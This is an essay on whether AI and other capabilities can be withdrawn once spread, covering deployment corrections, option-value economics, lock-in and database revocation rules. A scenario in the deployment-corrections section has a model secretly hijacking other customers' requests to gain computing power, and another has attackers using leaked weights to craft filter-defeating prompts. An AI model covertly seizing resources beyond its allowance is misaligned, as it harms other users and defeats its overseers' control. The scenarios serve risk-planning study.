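# Reversibility and revocability as safety mechanisms: can a granted capability be withdrawn once it has spread?

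## What it means to withdraw a capability

A grant is revocable if somebody can later end it. The grant might be a customer's account with an AI company, a password to a database, or a file that anyone can download, and how fully the grantor can withdraw it varies greatly among these. Reversibility is a stronger property, because a decision is reversible only if somebody can also undo what followed from it. A bank that closes a fraudster's account has revoked the fraudster's access, but it has reversed the fraud only if it gets the money back.

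Both properties matter for AI because developers keep learning what a system can do after they have released it, and they will want to withdraw it if they discover a danger. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why some discoveries come only after release. First, testing before release cannot reproduce every user, attacker and connected system that a model will meet. Second, a released model can become far more capable when someone connects it to outside tools or runs it inside software that splits a large task into small ones, and the developer's original tests covered neither.

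### Models, weights, agents and two kinds of "capability"

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts over many examples. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the weights as governing how the model prioritises different aspects of its input and capturing what it has learned. Anyone with the file of weights, suitable software and enough computing hardware can run the model without anything more from its developer.

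*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. That data may be medical notes, texts in a minority language, or examples chosen to make the model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. An API (application programming interface) is a set of rules through which one piece of software sends requests to another. When a company sells a model through an API, the customer's program sends text to the company's servers and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on those servers. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. It creates files, acts on websites and hands tasks to other agents.

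AI and computer security use the word "capability" differently. In AI, a capability is something a system can do, or enables its user to do, such as finding flaws in software. In computer security, it is an unforgeable reference that lets whoever holds it use a resource. Below, "capability" on its own has the AI meaning, and "capability token" refers to the security object. An operator can cancel an agent's capability token for a database in a second, but doing so doesn't make the agent any worse at querying databases.

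### Ending use, ending permission, undoing effects

A company that announces it is withdrawing a model may be doing any of three things. It may block future use, so that the next request fails. It may end legal permission, so that anyone who keeps using the model is breaking a contract or a law, whether or not anything stops them. Or it may try to undo the model's effects, for instance by repairing a system that an agent damaged.

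O'Brien and colleagues worked through a case in which a developer can end a user's access but may be unable to contain the harm. A user has designed a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. The developer can disable the account, but if the user has already received the design and circulated it widely, containment has failed and no later change to the model will repair it. They still recommend restricting the model, since this may stop the next user from getting the same help. At that point, the restriction is useful only for preventing future incidents.

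Use of a capability can also continue after permission is withdrawn. The Tech Policy Press commentary *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for outlawing downloadable models that fail a safety assessment. A US ban would reach the platforms that host the files and the cloud companies that rent out servers to run them. It would not easily reach facilities, companies and customers outside US jurisdiction, for which the commentary proposes international cooperation, particularly with China. The ban may therefore end neither permission nor use for a user abroad, while a US user with the file on a private machine would lose permission but could keep using the model until someone found out.

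### What the grantor still controls

Which of these acts a grantor can perform depends on whether it handed over use through a gate, a credential that others may pass on, or a copy. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed, where outsiders cannot use it, to fully open, where anyone can download the weights, data and code without restriction. For withdrawal, the important threshold is the level at which the weights become downloadable.

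With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's servers and every request goes through the provider. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the provider can still do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A repair on the server reaches every customer at once. The provider keeps this control even when customers can fine-tune the model through an API, because the altered version also stays with the provider. Researchers have removed a closed model's safety training through such fine-tuning, but according to Toh and Jain the provider can detect the attack and revoke the attacker's access.

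Cutting off access to a hosted model does not take back the answers customers already have. A customer with enough answers can train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The result is a derivative (a model made from another, whether by distillation, further training, merging or compression), and the original provider does not control access to it. The provider's control also depends on nobody stealing the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft, though they thought current security might not hold against sophisticated attackers.

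API customers typically prove their right to use a model with a key, a long string of characters that their software sends with each request. The server checks the key, but the key alone does not show who is behind the request, so access is easy to pass on. A company can build a product around its key, and thousands of strangers may then use the model through that product. The grantor can cancel the key, but it has no direct view of those users. O'Brien and colleagues noted that paying customers are fairly easy to identify, while the users of applications built on a model are harder, and that finding them may require identity checks and data-sharing by the company in between. Without that help, the grantor must either leave the key active, which lets a misuser continue, or cancel it and cut off everyone who uses the product.

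A grantor is in a much weaker position once it has given out a copy. When someone downloads a model's weights, the developer loses every power on Toh and Jain's list over that copy. The downloader can copy the model again, modify it, host it independently or redistribute it, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible in this sense. The developer also cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). It may therefore never learn that it has a reason to want the weights back. Published data raise the same difficulty, and know-how is even harder to withdraw because a person who has learned a method has no file to delete.

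Some control remains after a model has spread. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take it down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though a motivated one can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version, but users don't have to adopt it. The largest models also need hardware that few people own. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues observed that most AI deployments, particularly large ones, ran on cloud companies' clusters, and proposed that those companies help detect and shut down harmful deployments, including those of open models.

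That would be another access control, run by someone else, and it may be quite valuable for the very largest models. It does not help with a model that fits on a laptop. It is also not obviously effective where it matters most, because *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attributes the misuse risk from the largest open models mainly to well-resourced actors, who are also best able to buy their own machines or rent them abroad.

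### One model, 1,000 customers

Suppose a developer offers a model to 1,000 customers and later decides to withdraw it. If all 1,000 use the model through the developer's server, the developer switches off the server. If all 1,000 have downloaded the weights, and 10 of them have broken the licence by using the model for a forbidden purpose, the developer takes down the download page and ends whatever licences it can.

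What happens to the downloads depends on the licence. Meta may terminate the licence of a customer who breaches its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), and that customer must then delete the model and stop using it. The Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence, instead grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission, subject to its conditions.

| After the decision to withdraw | Server | Download, Llama 3.2 terms | Download, Apache 2.0 terms |
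|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who can still run the model | 0 | 1,000, plus anyone they gave a copy | 1,000, plus anyone they gave a copy |
| Customers who break the licence by carrying on after the decision | Nobody can carry on | The 10, who must delete their copies once the developer terminates their licences | None who keep to its conditions |
| Past effects undone | None | None | None |

In the middle column, the developer can terminate a licence only for breach, because Meta's licence contains no other ground except a clause about customers who sue over intellectual property. The other 990 customers have not breached the licence, so the developer cannot terminate theirs even if it discovers that the model is dangerous. Even the 10 may dispute what they have to delete. The duty to delete covers the original model and "any portion thereof", but the licence makes customers the owners of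 the modifications they make. A fine-tuned version presumably contains a portion of the original, but a customer who wanted to keep it could argue that it is their own modification.

A government could change the second row by banning the model, at least for customers within its reach. The first row would not change until someone enforced the ban against each holder, and the developer may not know who the holders are.

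The bottom row is the same in all three columns. The server customers keep the code the model wrote for them and the reports they have already sent out. If one of them ran an agent that deleted a folder last week, switching off the server does not restore the folder.

The server also makes partial withdrawal possible, which the table doesn't show. A developer with a gate could cut off the 10 offenders and leave 990 customers undisturbed, or let everyone keep access and disable only the function that caused the trouble.

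### The "deployment corrections" proposal

O'Brien and colleagues focused on that range of partial responses in a September 2023 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. At the time, public work on catastrophic risk from AI concentrated on assessing models before release. Others had already argued that developers should keep control over access. Toh and Jain credit Shevlane with the idea of "structured access", in which a developer provides a capability through a controlled interface so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. O'Brien and colleagues asked what the developer should do when something goes wrong.

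Its answer was a graded set of "deployment corrections". In the mildest, the developer blocks particular users or allows only those on an approved list. The developer can next limit how often people use the model, for example by capping requests per hour. It can also reduce what the model does by filtering its outputs, shortening the text it can take into account at once, withdrawing the option to fine-tune, or limiting how far it acts on its own. The developer can also prohibit high-stakes uses. The most severe correction is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it and its associated data. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market in June 2026 after a US export-control order, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

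The scheme was tried on invented incidents. In one, a user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug, and the model secretly hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power for the task. About 15% of requests start producing irrelevant answers. This exceeds the 3% limit on unsatisfactory answers, so the service is automatically suspended for all but a few essential users. Staff shut down the rest once they suspect a hack.

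In another scenario, the leak of a model's weights forces a rival company to withdraw its own hosted model. Attackers use the leaked model to craft prompts that defeat the hosted model's filters. The hosted model's developer considers keeping it available only to approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and removes it altogether.

All of this depends on the developer, or another party upstream, keeping control of access, which the authors called a prerequisite. They wanted partners who hold a copy of the weights to be obliged to comply with the developer's corrections, and they wanted contracts to tell customers in advance that corrections might come. They excluded openly released models such as BLOOM and Llama 2 from the scheme because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". The proposal is therefore advice about what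 control to keep, and it includes no method for recovering a copy once that control is lost. The authors thought it unclear whether regulators could require developers to keep control.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, as necessary, if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. Once the weights are in circulation, a recall would probably involve little more than taking down the file and ending any licences that can be ended. The code requires signatories to protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish or securely delete them, which makes sense because published weights are no longer secret. It also gives staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer may start with vetted users on an API, widen access as it monitors what people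 do, and withhold the downloadable weights at first.

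## The value and the cost of being able to reverse a decision

A developer that keeps its model on a server can withdraw it later, but hosted access is less useful than a download to customers who want to run the model on their own machines or alter it freely. The developer accepts this drawback even if it never withdraws the model. In the 1970s, economists used the example of a forest to work out when such a sacrifice is worth making.

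### Quasi-option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered authorities who must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing how much people will value the forest later. If the authorities preserve it and then learn that the timber is worth more, they can still log, but if they log first and then learn that the forest was worth more, they cannot get it back. An ordinary comparison of average benefits misses this asymmetry because it assumes the authorities must settle their whole plan today. As Sunstein (2008) reports in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Arrow and Fisher advised reducing the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to reflect the options it closes.

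Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Economists call the extra value of the reversible choice its quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, describes it as the value of learning, conditional on preservation. It does not depend on risk aversion, so a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes should still count it.

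Sunstein quotes three conditions that Fisher later gave for such a value to exist. The decision-maker must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, must expect to learn more over time, and must face at least one irreversible alternative.

### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to the choice between hosted access and open weights. The numbers here are illustrative, picked to keep the arithmetic easy.

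Suppose a model will be in use for two periods. Hosted release yields a benefit of 6 in each period, and open release yields 10. After period 1, the developer finds with probability 0.2 that the model is dangerous. A dangerous model that is still available in period 2 produces a loss of 50 in that period instead of a benefit. The developer can switch off a hosted model before period 2 but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one.

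| | Model is sound (probability 0.8) | Model is dangerous (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 8 |
| Hosted release, withdrawn if dangerous | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 10.8 |

Open release has a positive average value, so a developer that considered only that option would go ahead. Hosted release has an average value 2.8 higher, even though it yields 40% less in every period when the model is sound.

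The quasi-option value is how much more hosting is worth to a developer that takes future learning into account than to one that ignores it. A developer that ignores it must fix its plan for period 2 now. Leaving the hosted model on would bring an average of 4.8 − 10 = −5.2 in that period, so its best hosting plan is to host the model for one period and then switch it off whatever happens. That plan is worth 6, and publishing the weights is worth 8, so this developer would publish. A developer that expects to learn values hosting at 10.8, so the quasi-option value is 10.8 − 6 = 4.8.

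The developer's overall gain from learning is smaller, at 2.8, because it could have had 8 anyway by publishing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole, though the value of information sets a bound on option value. Investment economists who follow Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use "option value" for something closer to the 2.8, which often causes confusion.

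Hosting is the better choice in this example only because all of Fisher's conditions hold. If the developer knew the model was sound, open release would be worth 20 and hosting 12. If the developer could never learn about the danger, open release would be worth 8 and hosting 6. If it could recall every download, open release would be worth 10 + 8 = 18, and the developer would have no reason to accept the lower benefit of hosting.

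Suppose withdrawal sometimes fails, perhaps because somebody has stolen the weights or trained a derivative on the model's answers. If withdrawal works with probability *q*, hosted release is worth 10.8 − 10(1 − *q*), where the 10 is the 0.2 chance of danger multiplied by the loss of 50. Hosted release then beats open release only if *q* is greater than 0.72. Below that, withdrawal fails too often to justify giving up a good deal of the benefit of open release.

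The developer can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a sound model. If withdrawal of a dangerous model always works, but the developer wrongly withdraws a sound one with probability *a*, hosted release is worth 10.8 − 4.8*a*. It is worth less than open release once *a* exceeds about 0.58. The two kinds of error add up, so if withdrawal works only nine times in ten, this threshold drops to 0.375.

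A developer that is free to publish later can do better than either row of the table by hosting the model in period 1 and releasing the weights in period 2 if the model turns out to be sound. This gives 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. The option is closer to the redwood case, in which preserving the forest leaves logging available. The calculation assumes that one period of use settles whether the model is dangerous. If some doubt remains, publishing still carries the original risk, but with a lower probability that the model is dangerous.

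The result is less general than an all-or-nothing example suggests. Real developers choose among many degrees of access, and Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modifying when the decision-maker can choose how far to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* examined when the prospect of learning should make people more cautious about irreversible investments. Its results suggest that this effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, and that it holds if information is more valuable to a more flexible decision-maker. It fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

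Whether hosted or open release is better also depends heavily on the probability of danger. With perfect withdrawal and no later publication, hosted release is better only if that probability is above about 0.15. At 0.1, open release is worth 14 and hosted release 11.4. A developer therefore needs a fairly good estimate of that probability before release, when it knows least about the danger.

### Collingridge's dilemma

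David Collingridge centred his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* on this difficulty. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, change has become expensive and slow. His example, recounted in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), was the car. In 1908 its design was still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but other technologies had come to depend on the car as it was.

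An untouched redwood forest is as easy to preserve next year as it is now, so the authorities lose no control while they study it. But when a technology is in use, people build on it while its overseers are still learning about it. In the worked example, *q* would therefore fall during period 1. The developer could still switch off the server, but it might not be willing to once hospitals and banks had connected their systems to the model.

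Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and recommended corrigible decisions. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they correct it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that in practice this meant choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a mistake would cost to remedy, since there is less to write off. It also meant preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialised infrastructure. This sacrifices economies of scale, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive.

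Croy objects that this leaves the buyer unable to decide how much flexibility to buy. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, or the cost of failing to. Mistakes are certain to happen, but if they are trivial, an expensive system for correcting them is a waste. The worked example supports Croy's objection, because a developer that cannot distinguish a 10% chance of danger from a 20% chance cannot judge whether hosting is worth the cost.

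This defeats Collingridge's claim that he can do without prediction, but much of his advice still holds. Croy himself argued that most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and full knowledge. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Where knowledge is scarce, Croy recommends pursuing several options and making sure that some can be corrected. An AI developer that has watched people use four models in a series can better guess how they will use the fifth, though a new capability could still surprise it.

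Croy thought that a pressing problem, or a race to be first to market, could justify a less flexible route. But according to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle to correction, because rivals who are all improving the same design stop looking at alternatives.

### Lock-in through increasing returns

Economists have a more exact account of why controlling a technology late is expensive. David (1985) illustrates it with the typewriter keyboard in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes arranged his typewriter's keys, in what became the QWERTY layout, to stop the type bars from jamming. By the 1880s rival designs had removed that problem, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

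David gave three causes. First, machines and skills had to match, because a keyboard is useful only with a typist who knows it. Second, each additional QWERTY user made the system cheaper for the others, since typists learned the layout that offices had and offices bought the layout that typists knew. Third, the investment in training was hard to undo. Manufacturers could change keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

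*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models people who arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person keeps what they choose, and every adoption makes that technology more attractive to the next person.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example with two technologies, A and B. With no previous adopters, a person who prefers B gets 10 from B and 8 from A. Each technology's payoff rises by 0.1 per adopter, so once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even this person does better with A. Before that point, the lead rises and falls as if by coin tosses. Arthur proved that it eventually crosses either this threshold or the corresponding one for B with probability one, after which every new adopter chooses the same technology.

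Suppose technology A has 80 adopters and technology B has 50. A person who prefers B gets a payoff of 16 from A and 15 from B, so a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would lead them to choose B. After another 100 people have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 11. Small taxes or subsidies therefore stop working after lock-in, and a government that wants users to abandon a model must pay more as the model becomes more popular. Arthur (1989) adds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that rational expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the tendency toward lock-in.

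Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed how often lock-in leaves people with a bad technology. They argued that if people can foresee that a rival technology will be better, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replied that in the typical cases nobody knew early on which technology to promote. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard, QWERTY's rival, came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, judged QWERTY a highly efficient answer to the problems of its day.

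QWERTY is thus weak evidence that markets settle on inferior technologies. But for withdrawal, it matters only whether a standard is hard to leave, and railways show this more clearly. George Stephenson took the 4 feet 8½ inch gauge from coal tramways near Newcastle. None of the original equipment remains in use, and engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's today. If one railway changed its gauge alone, its trains could no longer run on neighbouring lines.

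If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, lock-in may have a limit, because users have a strong reason to coordinate and leave a model that endangers them. They have much less reason to leave if the victims are outsiders, for example when somebody uses the model to design a pathogen.

### Hold-up and the value of binding oneself

The developer's power to withdraw a model also puts its customers' investments at risk. A hospital that builds its record-keeping around a hosted model spends money on software and staff training that would be worth much less with any other model. After the hospital has spent that money, the provider can raise the price or end access, and the hospital has little bargaining power. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A hospital that expects it will invest less, or not at all.

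Option theory predicts the same reluctance, because the hospital can delay its investment but can't reverse it. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, noted that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, so stability and credibility matter in any policy meant to encourage it. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with decisions by Canadian copper mines to add capacity, and found that it explained the size and timing of the investments satisfactorily. Copper mines differ greatly from AI services, so this result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

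The freedom to revoke can hurt the grantor. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how James I raised about £100,000 in London in 1617, at 10% for one year. He paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. By the 1630s the Crown could not borrow from London or abroad.

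After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Because borrowing rose while interest rates fell, North and Weingast infer that lenders thought the government had become much less likely to cheat them.

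This evidence comes from one country, whose government wanted so much money because it was at war with France. The improvement also took time, since a £1 million loan still carried 14% interest in March 1694. North and Weingast accept that economic conditions contributed, but argue that these cannot explain the speed and size of the change. Their explanation is plausible, and it describes a concrete way a ruler can gain by giving up a power.

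The hold-up objection applies only to customers who must invest in something specific to one provider. A customer who can switch models in an afternoon has little to fear. For the others, the worked example gives a rough idea of how much reluctance would matter. If fear of withdrawal lowers the benefit of hosting from 6 a period to *y*, hosted release is worth 1.8*y*, and open release is worth more once *y* drops below about 4.4, a loss of about a quarter of the benefit.

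The English case does not favour irrevocable grants either, because the Crown could still change the terms of a loan in a crisis if Parliament agreed. It lost the power to do so alone. A comparable AI provider would keep the power to withdraw a dangerous model, but an independent body would have to agree that danger was the real reason. In the example, this requirement would lower *a*, and it might also lower *q* if the body were slow.

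A provider's good reputation is a weaker substitute. North and Weingast point out that kings broke their promises when war threatened their survival, because a king who might not survive cared little about future loans. A company near bankruptcy is in a similar position. Even a trustworthy provider can make promises only for itself. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the US export-control order of June 2026.

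Customers can avoid the problem by downloading the model's weights, because nobody can then cut off their access. Firms sometimes escape hold-up in a similar way, by merging with a supplier. But the developer can no longer withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, which is a serious drawback where that danger is substantial.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Keeping an option open usually means delaying something, and delay can cause permanent losses. Sunstein favours paying to preserve options but warns that all the available choices often have irreversible effects. For example, cutting the use of fossil fuels may push a country towards nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks, and money spent on equipment to reduce emissions cannot be recovered. Fisher found it unclear, in the abstract, whether uncertainty about the climate was a reason to delay investment in control or to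 make it sooner. In an earlier article, Sunstein argued that trying to take precautions against every risk would rule out every possible step, including doing nothing.

Suppose that releasing a model openly would speed up medical research, and that some patients die because it is hosted instead. Those deaths are as irreversible as the loss of a forest. In the worked example, an extra loss of 2.8 from hosting would cancel its advantage.

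The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues that the risks on both sides of a decision are not always equivalent. Its example is saving energy to avoid drilling offshore oil wells, where it sees catastrophic risk in drilling and no appreciable risk in saving energy. This is an advocate's example, but the logic is sound and consistent with Sunstein's own conclusion that the irreversible losses from warming justified the irreversible costs of cutting emissions. Considering option value does not remove the need to compare the sizes and probabilities of the losses.

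Under the rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), an investor should stop waiting once the loss from deferral exceeds the expected value of the information it would bring. For the developer that hosts first and may publish later, hosting in period 1 gives up 4 in benefit but avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so it should wait to publish. If the probability of danger were below 0.08, the average loss avoided would be less than 4, and the developer should publish at once.

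Delay is a much stronger objection to withholding a model than to hosting it. A withheld model benefits nobody outside the company, and the developer learns less from it because some dangers appear only in use. Customers of a hosted model get most of the benefit in the example, 6 out of 10, and their use produces the evidence the developer is waiting for.

Sunstein describes a second sense of irreversibility, in which a loss is final because the thing lost was unique and no sum of money is equivalent to it. He had species and wild places in mind, but some readers will think the same of deaths and refuse to trade them for any amount of convenience. They will reject the arithmetic in the example, which sets the harm at 50 and so treats it as worth exactly five periods of open access. They still have to choose, though, and either choice may lead to deaths.

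Hosting can also close off options, which the example ignores. Arthur's model applies to hosted services as much as to open ones. If customers build on hosted models for years while developers hold back the weights, open alternatives may fall so far behind in tools and trained users that few people would switch. The developer could still publish the weights, but doing so might no longer bring the benefit of 10 a period that made publication attractive.

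## How revocation works along a chain of grants

Withdrawing access may fail because the recipient has already passed some of it on. A company that buys access to a hosted model may share it with a contractor, whose software may share it with an AI agent. If the provider then cuts off the company, somebody must decide what happens to the contractor's and the agent's access, which may also come from another legitimate source. Designers of shared databases faced this problem in the 1970s and worked out exact rules for it.

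### Grants as a graph with timestamps

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) sets out the authorization rules for System R, a database that IBM was developing. System R had no central administrator in the usual sense. Whoever created a table held every right over it and could grant other users the right to read, add, change or delete its rows. The creator could also attach a "grant option", which let the recipient grant the same right to others. The grants form a directed graph, in which each user is a point and each grant is an arrow from giver to recipient.

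Griffiths and Wade defined revoking a grant as putting the authorisation records in exactly the state they would be in if the grantor had never made the grant and everyone had otherwise issued the same commands in the same order.

Suppose A creates a table and the following grants of the right to read it all carry the grant option:

- Time 10: A grants to B.
- Time 15: A grants to C.
- Time 20: B grants to D.
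- Time 25: D grants to E.
- Time 30: C grants to D.

At time 40, A revokes B's right. If A had never granted B that right, B could not have passed it to D at time 20, and D could not have passed it to E at time 25. C's grant to D at time 30 would still have succeeded, because C's right came from A. D therefore keeps the right to read the table, and E loses it.

The database reaches this result without replaying the history. It deletes A's grant to B, finds that B has no other source, and deletes B's grant to D. It then looks for the earliest grant that D still holds, which is C's at time 30, and deletes every grant that D made before then, including the one to E. If E had made any grants, the database would repeat the procedure on those. Revocation that continues down the chain in this way is called cascading.

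Timestamps are necessary because users can grant rights in circles. Suppose A grants a right to X, X grants it to Y, and Y grants it back to X. If A revokes X's right, X still holds a grant from Y, and Y still holds one from X. A rule that only checked whether each user still held a grant would let both keep access, even though neither is still linked to the owner. Under the timestamp rule, Y's grant to X cannot support X's earlier grant to Y, so both lose access.

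E's loss is harder to justify, since D has a valid right from C and could grant E access again immediately. *Database Security*, a set of Purdue University course slides, describes variants that ignore timestamps to avoid cascades. These variants keep a user's grants as long as that user has the right from any other source, so E would keep access through D. Such a system needs another way to detect circular grants, such as tracing every user's right back to the owner.

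The better rule depends on why A revoked B's access. If B was a thief, A may want someone to review everyone who got access through B, and E's loss of access forces D to decide again whether E should have it. If B merely left the project, E has lost access for no good reason.

Ronald Fagin showed in 1978 that the original mechanism could also remove too much by its own standard. When one user grants the same right to the same person twice, System R records only the earlier grant. Griffiths and Wade chose this because replacing the early timestamp with a later one could remove support from grants that the recipient had made in between. But suppose D repeats its grant to E at time 35. In the imagined history, this second grant succeeds because D has the right from C by then, so E should keep access when A revokes B. System R has recorded only the grant from time 25, and deletes it. Fagin's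 modified mechanism records both grants and keeps the one from time 35. He proved that the modified mechanism gives the correct result.

Even a correct cascade does not give the owner full control. Users can revoke only grants they made themselves, so in the example A cannot directly revoke D's right. A would have to revoke C's right as well, or persuade C to revoke D's. A also cannot inspect D's other sources, so A cannot predict whether D will keep the right.

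Griffiths and Wade proposed labelled grants as a partial remedy. If A labels its grant to B, and B passes the right to D under the same label, A's revocation ends D's labelled grant even if B still has the right from somebody else. A can therefore be sure of revoking one chain, which is useful when B was only meant to be a go-between. D can still use a separate grant from C.

### Revocation without a cascade

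Commercial relational databases base their access control on the System R model, according to Purdue University. The model's cascading revocation proved disruptive in organisations. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an employee who is promoted and no longer needs the rights that went with the old job. When the employer revokes those rights, the cascade also deletes the rights that the employee had properly granted to colleagues, and every right that those colleagues granted in turn. Somebody has to reissue them all, and programs that relied on them stop working in the meantime.

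Bertino and colleagues therefore proposed non-cascading revocation. The database removes the employee's right but treats the grants the employee made with it as if the revoker had made them. In the example, B loses access, and B's grant to D at time 20 becomes a grant from A to D, still dated 20. This earlier grant supports D's grant to E at time 25, so E keeps access too.

| After A revokes B | Cascading, with timestamps | Cascading, timestamps ignored | Non-cascading |
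|---|---|---|---|
| B | Loses access | Loses access | Loses access |
| C | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| D | Keeps it, through C | Keeps it, through C | Keeps it, through A and C |
| E | Loses access | Keeps it, through D | Keeps it, through D |

The non-cascading method makes the records misleading because they list A as the source of a grant that A never made and may not know about. If D later misuses the table, an investigator would wrongly conclude that A had chosen to trust D. Bertino and colleagues suggested either telling A which grants it is about to inherit or keeping a log of who originally made them. Telling A seems better for safety because A can then refuse to inherit a grant that looks dangerous, while a log helps only if someone checks it.

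They also added negative authorisations, which are explicit records that a user may not have access. In their model, a negative authorisation overrides any permission the user holds, but the permissions stay on record and work again once somebody lifts the block. A grantor who suspects a user can therefore suspend that user's access during an investigation. Ordinary cascading revocation would delete the chain of grants below the suspect, and people would have to rebuild it after a false alarm.

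Suspending a user in this way does not suspend anyone further down the chain. If A blocks D, D can no longer read the table or make or revoke grants, but E can still read it until A blocks E separately. This is suitable when only D's account is in doubt, but it is a serious weakness if D is an attacker who has already given access to accomplices.

### Propagation, dominance and resilience

By 2001 databases offered several kinds of revocation. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies them by three choices the revoker makes. Each choice has two options, which gives eight kinds in all.

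Propagation is how far a revocation reaches down the chain. A local revocation affects only the person it names, while a global one also affects those who depend on that person. Cramer and Casini give an example of each in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*. The permissions an employee gave to others should normally stay if the employee moves to another post, but the employer should remove them if the employee has abused a position of trust.

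Dominance concerns people who hold the same right from several grantors. Suppose A has granted a right directly to D, and B and C, who hold it only from A, have also granted it to D. If A revokes D's right weakly, D loses A's grant and keeps the other two. If A revokes it strongly, D loses all three, because B and C depend on A. If B revokes it strongly, D keeps C's grant, because C does not depend on B.

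A revocation is resilient if later grants cannot override it. If Alice only deletes Bob's permission to read a file, a colleague with the grant option can give it back. If she instead issues a negative authorisation, the colleague's new grant has no effect until Alice lifts the block.

A provider that has caught somebody using a model for a dangerous purpose would probably want a global, strong and resilient revocation, which is also the hardest kind to define correctly. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues found in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that the original definition leaves a security hole when several people issue negative authorisations.

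The original definition can fail with only five users. Suppose A, the owner, grants a right to B and C, who both grant it to D, and D grants it to E. B and C each decide that E is dangerous and issue a negative authorisation against E. Under the original definition, B's block cancels D's grant to E only if D depends on B for the right. D does not, because D also has the right through C. C's block fails because D also has the right through B. E therefore keeps access, even though every chain from A to E passes through someone who has barred E.

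A safe definition exists, but Cramer and colleagues proved that it makes deciding whether a user has access NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty disappears if users form a tree-shaped hierarchy. Limiting the length of chains also helps, but the computing time can still grow as the number of users raised to the power of that limit, so the limit has to be low. A grantor who expects to need this kind of revocation therefore has a technical reason to restrict how far recipients can pass a right on.

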